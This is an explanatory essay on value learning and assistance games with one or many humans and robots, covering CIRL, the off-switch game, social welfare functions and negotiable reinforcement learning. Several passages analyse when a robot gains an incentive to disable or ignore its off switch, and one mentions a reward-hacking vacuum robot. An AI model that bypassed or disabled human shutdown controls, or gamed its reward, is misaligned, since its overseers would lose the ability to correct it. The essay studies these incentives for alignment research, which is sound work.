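# Value learning with many humans and many robots

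## The game with one human and one robot

Value learning is the problem of getting an AI system to work out what people want from evidence such as their choices and corrections, instead of having a programmer write down an objective in advance. Written objectives often go wrong. For example, if a vacuum robot earns reward for each piece of dirt it cleans up, its best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. Most of the theory concerns one human with unknown preferences and one robot that learns those preferences and acts on them, where "robot" means any AI system of this kind, including a language model. In practice, N humans share, buy or compete over M robots, and results for N = M = 1 may not hold. Working out which results still hold requires understanding the two-player theory in some detail, especially its assumptions.

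The theory grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A reward function assigns a number to each state or action according to how much someone values it. An IRL algorithm infers a person's reward function from a record of their behaviour, assuming that the behaviour maximises or nearly maximises that function. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the algorithm also needs a prior or some other rule for choosing among them.

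In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to build a helpful robot. The first is that a robot that learns people want coffee in the morning could end up wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed goal of maximizing the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The more fundamental flaw is that IRL assumes the human is doing the task efficiently, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher would stop to point out where the spare coffee is.

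### A shared reward and a hidden parameter

To fix this, they made the human a player too, in a model they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Later authors mostly call it an assistance game. It has a set S of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions. It also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), a starting distribution over states and parameters, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

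The game begins with a state and a parameter θ drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action, and receive the same reward R. The human's policy can depend on θ and the history of play, while the robot's can depend only on the history, which does not include the rewards. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. The definition does not require the human to teach or the robot to learn; when they do, it is because this increases their shared expected reward.

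The office-supplies example is small enough to solve by hand. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The human moves first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees her batch and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expects this of her infers only that θ is below 0.5, plans for the average value of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own batch but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

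The mixed batch yields 1 + 50 = 51 in total, making two staples yields 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips yields 92θ. So she should make the mixed batch whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554, which is the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report. Someone who ignored the robot would make it only when θ is exactly 0.5. Averaged over all values of θ, the improvement is only about 0.27 on a total of 69, because the two policies agree for most values of θ. The theorem shows only that, in some games, expert behaviour is not the human's best reply to a robot that expects expert behaviour.

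The paper's simulations suggest that the effect extends beyond simple numerical examples. A program demonstrated routes across a grid for 500 randomly drawn reward functions, either heading straight for the best cell or choosing a route meant to be informative. In one example, the direct route went to the highest peak and stayed there, while the informative one visited both high areas. Informative routes left the robot with lower regret (the reward it missed by not knowing the reward function), whether the reward had 3 features or 10. No people took part, so although the result bears on how a human ought to demonstrate, it doesn't show whether people do so.

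The teaching result depends on the human and the robot sharing a payoff. The human gives up some immediate payoff to teach the robot because they both value everything it makes afterwards equally. If their payoffs differ, the same calculation can give her a reason to mislead the robot.

### One planner for two players

The policies in the example form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. When the players share a payoff, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because a change by either player produces another joint policy, which can't have a higher payoff. But a Nash equilibrium isn't always the best joint policy. For example, two friends who want to meet may both prefer one café, yet they are still in equilibrium if each goes to the other café because they expect to find their friend there.

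Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that every CIRL game reduces to a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the planning problem for one decision maker when the state is partly hidden. This makes the best joint policy easier to find. When several decision makers share a goal but see different things, the planning problem is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, and general algorithms for it take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem. POMDPs are also hard to solve, but much easier than Dec-POMDPs.

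The game can be recast as the problem of a coordinator who sees only what both players see, and so does not see θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. The human applies the rule to her own θ and acts. The coordinator observes her action and updates the probabilities over θ by Bayes' rule. Since θ is the only thing hidden from the coordinator, the new problem has only |S| · |Θ| states. There is then an optimal pair of policies that depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ. In a general Dec-POMDP, by contrast, the hidden state has to include each player's whole history of private observations.

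The reduction leaves the coordinator with many instruction sheets to choose from: 3¹⁰ = 59,049 with only three human actions and ten possible values of θ. It also requires the human's knowledge of θ to be the only private information in the game, which stops being true once several robots each see something different. And the players must be able to settle on their policies before the human learns θ. The paper acknowledges that nobody can program the human, and it leaves open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

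### Why a robot would leave its off switch alone

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. In their game, the robot is considering an action whose utility to the human is U. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

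A rational human presses the switch exactly when U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). That is never less than U and never less than 0, whatever U turns out to be, and the same must hold on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting for the human's decision is strictly better than acting at once or switching off whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6, because the human allows the action only when U is positive. The robot loses nothing by waiting and learns the sign of U from the human's decision.

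The result depends on the human choosing well. Suppose that in the same example she chooses wrongly with probability e, whether U is positive or negative. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the robot instead assigns probability 0.95 to the action being good, waiting is better only if e is below 0.05. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if she never errs. For a robot with a normally distributed belief, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive to wait rises with the variance of the belief and with how closely her decisions track U, and falls with the size of the expected utility times the chance that she overrules the robot. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends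 the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics of the two.

According to the original paper, a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more readily but produces less value for its user, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. A more serious limitation is that, in this game, the user's use of the switch is the only source of information about U. The paper acknowledges that if the robot could learn U in some other way, it might do best to disable the switch, learn U, and then decide for itself. The argument also assumes a single U for the robot to defer to, which several humans may not share.

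### How far such games can now be solved

For years researchers solved assistance games only on small grids with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a building game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human sees the target house, but both the human and the assistant place and break blocks on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. The pair gains one point for each correct placement or removal and loses one for each incorrect one.

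They first held the human fixed, using a model trained to imitate real players, and looked for the assistant's best response to it. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built none of the house when it had a memory of past play, and the best PPO variant built only 7%. They think this is because nearly every block the assistant places early in training is wrong, so it learns to do nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. One neural network predicts the goal, the human's next action, the value of the position and a promising move, and a tree search like that of the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan ahead. The resulting assistant built 27% of the house. Alone, the simulated human finished 71% of the house and needed 200 block actions. With the assistant, the pair finished 80%, and the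 human needed 158.

To prepare the AssistanceZero assistant to work with people, Laidlaw and colleagues trained it with a better human model, which combined imitation with planning. After a practice round, sixteen participants each built a house four times: alone, with this assistant, with one that had only learned to copy a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5, the copying assistant 1.7 and the expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. It responded to corrections too, removing a whole row of wrong blocks after the player had broken one or two.

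This is good evidence that the robot's half of a large assistance game is tractable. It is weaker evidence about the whole game, because the method finds a best reply to one fixed model of the human, and a human who adapted her teaching to the robot might do better still. The participants could also see the target on screen as a blueprint, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted.

Two papers from July 2026 study the joint problem. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a human and an assistant play a one-step game T times, with a θ that may change from round to round. Neither player knows the other's policy at the start. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. The paper's algorithms reach a fraction 1 − 1/e of it, about 63%, up to a total shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the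 shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4). If the players agree beforehand on a code the human can use to signal a change of plan, the total shortfall grows only as √T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall per round is a tenth without the code and a hundredth with it.

The 63% is 1 − 1/e, a familiar limit for problems with diminishing returns. Returns diminish here because an assistant's policy is a table with one response for each human action, and the human picks whichever entry suits her θ that day. The more good entries the table already has, the less each new one adds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do better unless two complexity classes, RP and NP, coincide, which few computer scientists expect. So even the one-step game is hard in the worst case. Their assistant also has an advantage over the CIRL robot, because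 it observes the reward after every round. The sequence of preferences must not depend on how the game is played.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look instead for games that are easy. In their example, the human wants one of two shapes built from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human places one more before the robot places the last. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 0.2 and interprets her move by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If she places her block on top, the robot is sure she wants B and completes it. If she places it at the side, the robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have done this half the time, so it raises its probability of A to only one third and still completes B. She therefore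 has no way of getting A.

One more round of reasoning fixes this. A human who wants B does better to place the block on top, because that makes an IRL robot certain of the goal. A robot that takes this into account can read a block at the side as a clear signal for A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round yields an optimal equilibrium of the full game, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side, if every goal has its own signals and sending them doesn't reduce the human's reward. These conditions exclude many games, including the office-supplies game, where the mixed batch lowered the human's reward by 0.02 and three batches are too few to give every value of θ its own signal. The proof also takes the limit in which the human is perfectly rational, and their only test is the block example.

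### Four cases

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger classified the delegation of tasks from humans to AI systems by the number of each. Their four categories are single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi, with the number of humans given first. An institution can count as one human if it is well enough organised internally, but they regard it as an open question when that is so. The off-switch paper goes further, allowing its "human" to represent even the whole human race.

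Critch and Krueger also argue that the single/single case is unlikely to last. Once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators have an incentive to sell copies, and rival groups have an incentive to build their own. Critch and Krueger also offer an optimistic reply, that people could handle these problems by non-technical means, as they did when they agreed to ban CFCs in 1987, 14 years after the discovery that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. Even then, somebody has to decide what a robot does when two of its users want different things.

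The two-player results above depend on three assumptions: the human and the robot share a payoff, all the evidence about what to value comes from one person, and one robot does all the inferring and acting on the machine's side, so that one imagined coordinator can plan for the pair. The cases differ in which of these assumptions they break.

| Case | Shared payoff | Single source of evidence | Single decision maker |
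|---|---|---|---|
| One human, one robot | holds | holds | holds |
| Many humans, one robot | fails if the humans want different things | fails | holds |
| One human, many robots | holds if every robot pursues her reward | holds | fails |
| Many humans, many robots | fails in general | fails | fails |

With many humans, the robot has no single "human's reward" to adopt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned this extension in 2016, describing a robot that tries to maximise collective utility for people with competing objectives. Economists define collective utility with a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one number to maximise. The robot's choice can depend on the rule. If one option gives two people utilities of 10 and 0 and another gives them 4 each, a robot that maximises the sum picks the first, and one that maximises the minimum picks the second.

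## Choosing one objective for several humans

A robot that knows exactly what each of its users wants still needs a rule for what to do when their wishes conflict. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several humans. One robot acts on behalf of N humans, called principals, each with her own reward function Rᵢ. Each principal tries to maximise her own Rᵢ, while the robot tries to maximise W(R₁, …, R_N), where W is a social welfare function. The robot starts out not knowing the reward functions, but choosing W would be hard even if it knew them all.

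The game is no longer fully cooperative, because one human may gain by deviating from the joint policy that maximises W. Suppose Alice can take an action worth 5 to her and nothing to Bob, or one worth 4 to each of them. A robot that maximises the sum of their rewards would favour the second action, but Alice prefers the first. This conflict remains even if everyone knows everyone's rewards.

The definition must also specify when to apply W. Fickinger and colleagues first applied it to the rewards in each state. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) applied it to each person's total over the robot's whole course of action. The choice makes no difference if W is the sum, but it can if W is the minimum. Suppose a household robot can do Alice's chores on Monday and Bob's on Tuesday, which is worth 10 to the person it serves that day and 0 to the other.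 Or it can help both a little each day, which is worth 1 per day to each. If the robot takes the minimum for each day and adds the results, taking turns scores 0 and helping both each day scores 2. If it takes the minimum of the two people's totals, taking turns scores 10 and helping both each day still scores 2.

### The sum, the minimum and the Nash product

The sum is the utilitarian choice of W and the minimum is the egalitarian one. A third candidate, the Nash product, comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. It multiplies each person's gain over her fallback, which is what she would get without an agreement. Each of the three can select a different option, even with two people and K = 3 options. In this example, each person's fallback is worth 0.

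| Option | Alice | Bob | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 24 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

A has the highest sum, C the highest minimum and B the highest Nash product. The Nash product depends on proportional changes in utility. Moving from A to B cuts Alice's utility by a third but triples Bob's, so the product doubles. Moving from B to C halves Alice's utility and raises Bob's by only a third, so the product falls.

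These numbers are based on the assumption that one unit of Alice's utility is worth the same as one unit of Bob's, which their choices can't establish. If Bob maximises expected utility, tripling all his utilities or adding 10 to each of them doesn't change any choice he would make, including choices between gambles, but it can change what the robot does.

If Bob's utilities are three times as large, the sums for A, B and C become 15, 17 and 16, so a robot that maximises the sum switches from A to B. A robot that maximises the minimum switches from C to B. A robot that maximises the Nash product still chooses B, because tripling one person's utilities triples the product for every option. If we instead add 10 to each of Bob's utilities, A still has the largest sum, since every option gains the same amount, but it now has the largest minimum and Nash product too. So the choice under the sum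 depends on the size of each person's units, the choice under the Nash product depends on where each person's zero is, and the choice under the minimum depends on both. The Nash product avoids comparing units between people, but using it requires knowing everyone's fallback.

A common response is to put everyone's utilities on the same scale. In one of their models, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's utilities over all the options add up to 1. In the table Alice's add up to 24 and Bob's to 8, so this has the same effect as tripling Bob's, and the sum favours B. This scaling also makes the result depend on which options are available. Suppose the robot could also choose an option D, worth 0 to Alice and 8 to Bob. Bob's total rises to 16, and the scaled sums for A, B, C and D are about 0.56, 0.52, 0.42 and 0.50. The robot now chooses A, although nobody's opinion of A or B has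 changed. Any scale reflects a judgement about how much each person's satisfaction matters, and people who dislike the outcome can reasonably dispute that judgement.

### Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. Harsanyi's theorem implies that if everybody agrees on the probabilities, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that stay fixed. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives this geometrically. A robot can choose between two policies at random, so the expected utilities it can reach form a convex region, one without dents. Each Pareto-optimal policy corresponds to a point on the edge of that region that is furthest in some direction,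 and the components of that direction are the weights.

For example, a robot that tosses a coin between A and B gives Alice 10 and Bob 2 on average. Choosing an option worth 9 to Alice and 2 to Bob would therefore be wasteful, although neither A nor B alone is better for both of them than that option.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, however. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, A is best when w is above 1/3, B when it is between 1/5 and 1/3, and C when it is below 1/5, so the theorem rules out none of the three. Giving Bob three times Alice's weight has the same effect as tripling his utilities and weighting the two equally, so choosing the weights is the same problem as choosing the units for each person's utilities.

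The theorem also has a version about group preferences. If a group ranks gambles as consistently as an expected-utility maximiser, and never ranks them against its members' unanimous preference, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes. A robot that maximises the minimum or the Nash product of people's expected utilities sometimes does, so it fails the first condition. Suppose it has one ticket to give to one of two people, worth 10 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving it to either person scores 0 on both measures, but tossing a coin gives each person an expected 5, for a minimum of 5 and a Nash product of 25.

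Many people would toss the coin anyway, because it gives Alice and Bob an equal chance. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that if the coin comes up for Alice, the robot should toss again for the same reason, and so it never hands over the ticket. This reply works only if fairness depends solely on what can still happen. If it matters that Bob has already had his chance, the robot can toss once and stop. So whether the sum is the right objective depends partly on whether past chances should count, and the utilities in the table don't include them.

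### Humans with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. The economist Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the theorem fails when they don't, as *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) recounts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out how a robot that makes a series of decisions and learns as it goes must behave when people disagree about the probabilities.

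In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and getting none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Before they see the cake, both prefer the second policy.

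A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't follow that policy. Whatever the colour, it gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below 1/3, splits the cake if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice everything if it is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it could use the colour to break the tie, but one of them would still expect no more than 20.

Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal policy has to do two things. It must use each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action will serve that person, and it must shift weight towards whoever predicted the robot's observations better. If a person starts with weight wᵢ, the weight after t observations is proportional to

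wᵢ × Pᵢ(o₁, …, o_t | a₁, …, a_{t−1}),

where Pᵢ is the probability that she would have given those observations in advance, given the robot's actions. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red. Their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. So the robot gives it to Alice, as the policy they both preferred requires.

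The shift can become very large over time. Suppose Alice thinks it rains on 80% of days and Bob thinks it rains on 40%. Each rainy day doubles Alice's weight relative to Bob's. If they start with equal weight, Alice has about 97% of the total after five rainy days in a row, even for decisions that have nothing to do with the weather.

Critch proves the result by combining the two people into one planning problem. In it, a hidden coin, weighted w₁ to w₂, decides whether the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or works as Bob believes and only his does. A policy that is best for this single POMDP is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob, so a single planner is still enough, as it was with one human. The robot learns about the coin by Bayes' rule, and its probability that the coin came up for Alice equals her current weight. But the coin is a fiction, as Critch points out,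 and being right about the weather doesn't make Alice's wishes more important.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell tested the behaviour in a small grid world with two goals. The first principal wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of failing. When every move did succeed, the robot first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes, that weight had grown about sixfold, and the robot turned towards goal 1. When moves could fail, the first one failed. The first principal had considered that impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and would have stayed there whatever happened next.

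Desai and colleagues also used 100 simulated runs from each point to estimate the reward the losing principal would expect. The second principal's expected reward stayed high until the robot turned towards goal 1, then fell sharply. The first principal's expected reward collapsed after the failed move. The researchers point out that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. This can happen even if everyone preferred the policy at the start, and the theorem assumes that nobody can break the agreement.

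### Whether the robot should settle bets

In effect, the robot is settling a bet between its owners, as Critch acknowledges. In the cake example, Alice and Bob each expect to gain 7 compared with splitting the cake, but their combined total is certain to be 10 lower. Whatever colour the cake is, one of them gets 30 and the other gets 0, whereas splitting it would have produced a total of 40.

In a paper he wrote in 1997, Mongin (2017) called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob prefer the same policy, but for contradictory reasons, and Mongin argued that such agreement should not bind the group. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed that if the group respects unanimity only when it doesn't rest on conflicting beliefs, the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, as Harsanyi proposed, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities.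 A robot built this way that gave Alice and Bob equal weight would put the chance of a red cake at 50% and would split the cake whatever its colour. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* derives the same separate averaging of utilities and beliefs from a related condition, that unanimity counts only under beliefs society can consider reasonable.

Averaging doesn't remove every difficulty. Some people can give only a range of probabilities for an event. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) reports that, for groups of such people, a variant of the Pareto principle is incompatible with respecting their tastes, even if they all start from the same set of probabilities.

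Critch answers the betting objection by arguing that refusing a bet both sides want makes a shared robot less attractive to both. If each party expects to do better with its own robot, they may build separate ones, which between two nations could mean an arms race. The loss in the cake example also depends on half a cake being worth more than half as much as a whole one. If half were worth 15, the bet would move utility from one person to the other without destroying any.

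The choice therefore depends on what the disagreement is about. If two people disagree about something irrelevant to the decision, like the colour of the cake, the robot loses little by refusing to bet, since they can bet with each other. If they disagree about whether a joint project will work, ignoring their beliefs may mean they don't share a robot at all. Even then, Critch's result applies only if each person knows what the others believe and still doesn't want to change her mind. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should try to learn from him before she bets against him.

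Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement. Critch notes that a policy of serving Alice alone is Pareto-optimal, though Bob would never agree to it, and that suitable weights don't guarantee each party more than it would get without a deal. A referee for *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often seem to choose a fair outcome over an efficient but unfair one. The referee also considered the method impractical because people may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough.

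### An off switch with several users

In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure of an action's utility does best to wait for a rational human's decision. Extending the model to three humans, which the original paper does not do, changes this result. Suppose the robot is unsure of everyone's utilities and maximises their sum, and each human votes to stop the action if it has negative utility for her.

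If the three humans' utilities are 3, 1 and −2, their sum S is 2 and the robot should act. But the third human would stop it, so the group forgoes a gain of 2 if any one person can use the switch. If the utilities are 1, 1 and −5, S is −3 and the robot should stop. But two of the three humans want it to continue, so the group loses 3 if the majority decides.

A majority vote gives the right answer in the first case, and a veto for each person does so in the second. In both cases the first two humans allow the action and the third objects, so no rule based only on these votes can be right in both. A single user's decision reveals the sign of U, which is all the robot needs to know. When there are several users, the robot can learn the sign of each person's utility from their decisions, but the sign of the sum also depends on how large each utility is.

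This can give the robot a reason to bypass the switch. Suppose it assigns probability p to the first case and 1 − p to the second. Acting at once is worth 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average. If anyone can veto the action, somebody always does, so waiting is worth 0. When p is 0.8, acting at once is worth 1, so the robot does better to ignore the switch. If the majority decides, the action always goes ahead, so waiting is worth the same as acting. When p is 0.5, both are worth −0.5, so the robot does better to switch itself off without asking.

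For any number of humans and any voting rule, waiting is at least as good as acting at once if the actions the humans would stop have an average S of zero or less. Waiting is at least as good as switching off if the actions they would allow have an average S of zero or more. Both conditions hold when there is a single rational user. If everyone has a veto, the second condition holds, because an action nobody objects to can't have a negative sum, but the first may not.

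The original result still holds if the voting rule matches the robot's objective. A robot that maximises the minimum utility should act exactly when nobody's utility is negative, which is when nobody would use a veto, so it has no reason to bypass the switch. But it would give up an action worth 100 to each of two people because a third would lose 1. A robot that maximises the sum could instead ask people how much they would gain or lose, but then they would have a reason to exaggerate.

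### Who counts as a principal

All these calculations take the list of principals as given, and adding one person can change which option is best. Suppose Carol lives next door to Alice and Bob, and options A, B and C in the table are worth 0, 1 and 6 to her. Adding her makes the sums 13, 12 and 14, so C replaces A as the option with the highest sum.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, divides the people whose objectives might count into two overlapping groups. Shareholders create, deploy, use, oversee or profit from an AI system, and stakeholders are affected by it. LaCroix expects the most serious failures where the two groups are made up of different people. In predictive policing, for example, a system that learns from arrest records sends more police to neighbourhoods they already patrolled heavily. This leads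 to more arrests there, which add to the data that sends police back. The residents are the most affected but have the least opportunity to correct the system.

Even the people directly involved may want different things. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within 24 hours pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues point out that Tay's creators mainly wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users mainly wanted entertainment and some wanted it to be offensive. An objective based only on the users' preferences would have differed from one that also included Microsoft's.

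One practical argument for a short list, made by Critch, is that if the parties who could build a shared system don't find it attractive enough, they will build separate ones, and the question of whose values the shared system ought to serve becomes moot. The best reply is that this shows who has to agree, but not whose interests matter. A policy can be Pareto-optimal for its two owners however much it harms their neighbours. Laws and liability can make the owners take that harm into account without making every neighbour a party to the deal.

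The opposite proposal is to count everybody and align AI with the values of humanity. LaCroix argues that no such set of values exists in a usable form. As more people are included, they have fewer specific preferences in common, and values that everyone might accept, such as fairness, are too vague to determine what a system should do. This is a strong objection to looking for shared values, but a social welfare function doesn't need them, because it can weigh a gain to one person against a loss to another. The difficulty is then choosing the weights and units, and counting more people requires more comparisons between people.

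### Whether to aggregate at all

LaCroix also objects to how current systems combine preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward fitted to people's comparisons of its outputs. According to LaCroix, this mostly aligns models with average preferences and smooths over legitimate disagreement. LaCroix accepts that feedback methods could preserve minority views in principle, but argues that companies have an incentive to offer one consistent product. The paper cites several alternatives, including jury learning, which keeps the judgements of different evaluators separate, and the Habermas Machine, which tries to approximate a structured democratic debate.

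On this view, there is no final objective for a robot to maximise. A system can be well aligned with one principal and badly aligned with another, so it is more useful to ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. Institutions have to keep answering that question, and the people affected need ways to contest the answer. LaCroix predicts that alignment will become harder as systems become more general, enter more settings and affect a wider range of people. The protein-folding system AlphaFold is a contrasting case because it has a precise goal and few principals. LaCroix presents the prediction as a structural claim and does not measure the effect.

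Some decisions produce only one outcome for everybody. Two users of a chatbot can get different answers, but two people who share a house have to live with the same wall colour. Whatever procedure they use to choose it, one of them gets more of what they want. If the procedure also never picks a policy when another would be better for everyone, and the two people agree on the probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem implies that their robot behaves as if it were maximising some weighted sum of their utilities. A debate or a vote may be a good way to settle the weights, but the resulting policy will still have them.

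That reply doesn't fully answer LaCroix, because inferring weights from a decision after it is made doesn't justify the decision. Bob may accept a colour he dislikes because he had a fair say, but reject the same colour if a programmer chose the weights. The reply also doesn't cover every case that RLHF handles. When two people can each have the answer they prefer, averaging their preferences may give both of them a worse one.

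## What a robot can infer from people who differ

A robot can't maximise the sum of people's rewards, or any other combination of them, until it knows something about those rewards. Suppose everybody behaves honestly, choosing what she likes best without trying to influence the robot. The robot can then learn everything it needs from one human's choices, but it may not be able to do so from the choices of several humans, however long it watches.

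Fickinger and colleagues show this in a game with K options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. In each of T rounds, the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets one of the N humans pull one. Each human knows what every arm is worth to her, and her values add up to 1. The robot sees which arm she pulls but not what she gets from it. She pulls arm a with probability proportional to e^(βR(a)), where R(a) is its value to her. The higher β is, the fewer mistakes she makes, and as β goes to infinity she always pulls her favourite. The robot's regret is how much average welfare it misses in total over the T rounds, compared with always pulling the arm that is best for the group.

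A robot might let the humans play for a while and then commit to one arm. With one human who makes no mistakes, its regret is zero, because she pulls the best arm while the robot watches and the robot pulls the same arm afterwards. Fickinger and colleagues cite an earlier result that if she makes mistakes but still suggests her best arm more often than any other, a robot that follows her most common suggestion has finite total regret, however long the game lasts. With several humans, though, they prove that regret can grow in proportion to the length of the game even if nobody makes mistakes.

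Two people and three arms are enough to show why.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Alice always pulls arm 1 and Bob always pulls arm 3, but arm 2 is best for the pair. A robot that commits to an arm it has seen them pull loses 0.1 per round, or 100 over 1,000 rounds.

No other strategy solves the problem. If Alice's values were (1, 0, 0) and Bob's were (0, 0, 1), they would pull the same arms as before, but arm 2 would be worthless to both. Since the robot can't tell the two cases apart, it pulls arm 2 in the same fraction q of rounds in each. It loses 0.1(1 − q) per round in the first case and 0.5q in the second. At least one of these losses is 1/12 (about 0.083) or more per round, whatever q is.

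The robot would do better if Alice and Bob made mistakes. With β = 5, Alice pulls arm 1 about 70.5% of the time, arm 2 26% and arm 3 3.5%. If she cared only about arm 1, she would pull it almost 99% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio between two of these frequencies is β times the difference in value between the arms. The robot can add these logarithms for Alice and Bob to work out that arm 2 is best for the two of them together. It doesn't need to know β, as long as β is the same for both. If Bob is simply more careful than Alice, the robot will conclude that he cares more.

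### Teachers who share an underlying reward

Learning from a group is easier if its members' values are all variations on a common set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) assumes that each teacher's reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights equal to a common set plus random noise. Each teacher acts optimally for her own weights, and the robot has to find a policy that does well under the common ones. The paper justifies this assumption with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar. People may share moral rules but apply them imperfectly, just as fluent speakers make grammatical mistakes.

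The benchmark is a policy that picks a teacher at random and copies her. Given enough teachers, standard IRL algorithms that match the average features of the demonstrations do about as well. With ten features and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires about 266,000 teachers to get within 1 unit of the benchmark with 95% confidence, when total reward can be as high as 32. Copying a random teacher is itself reasonably good. It falls short of the best policy by an amount that grows with the noise and, at worst, in proportion to the number of features.

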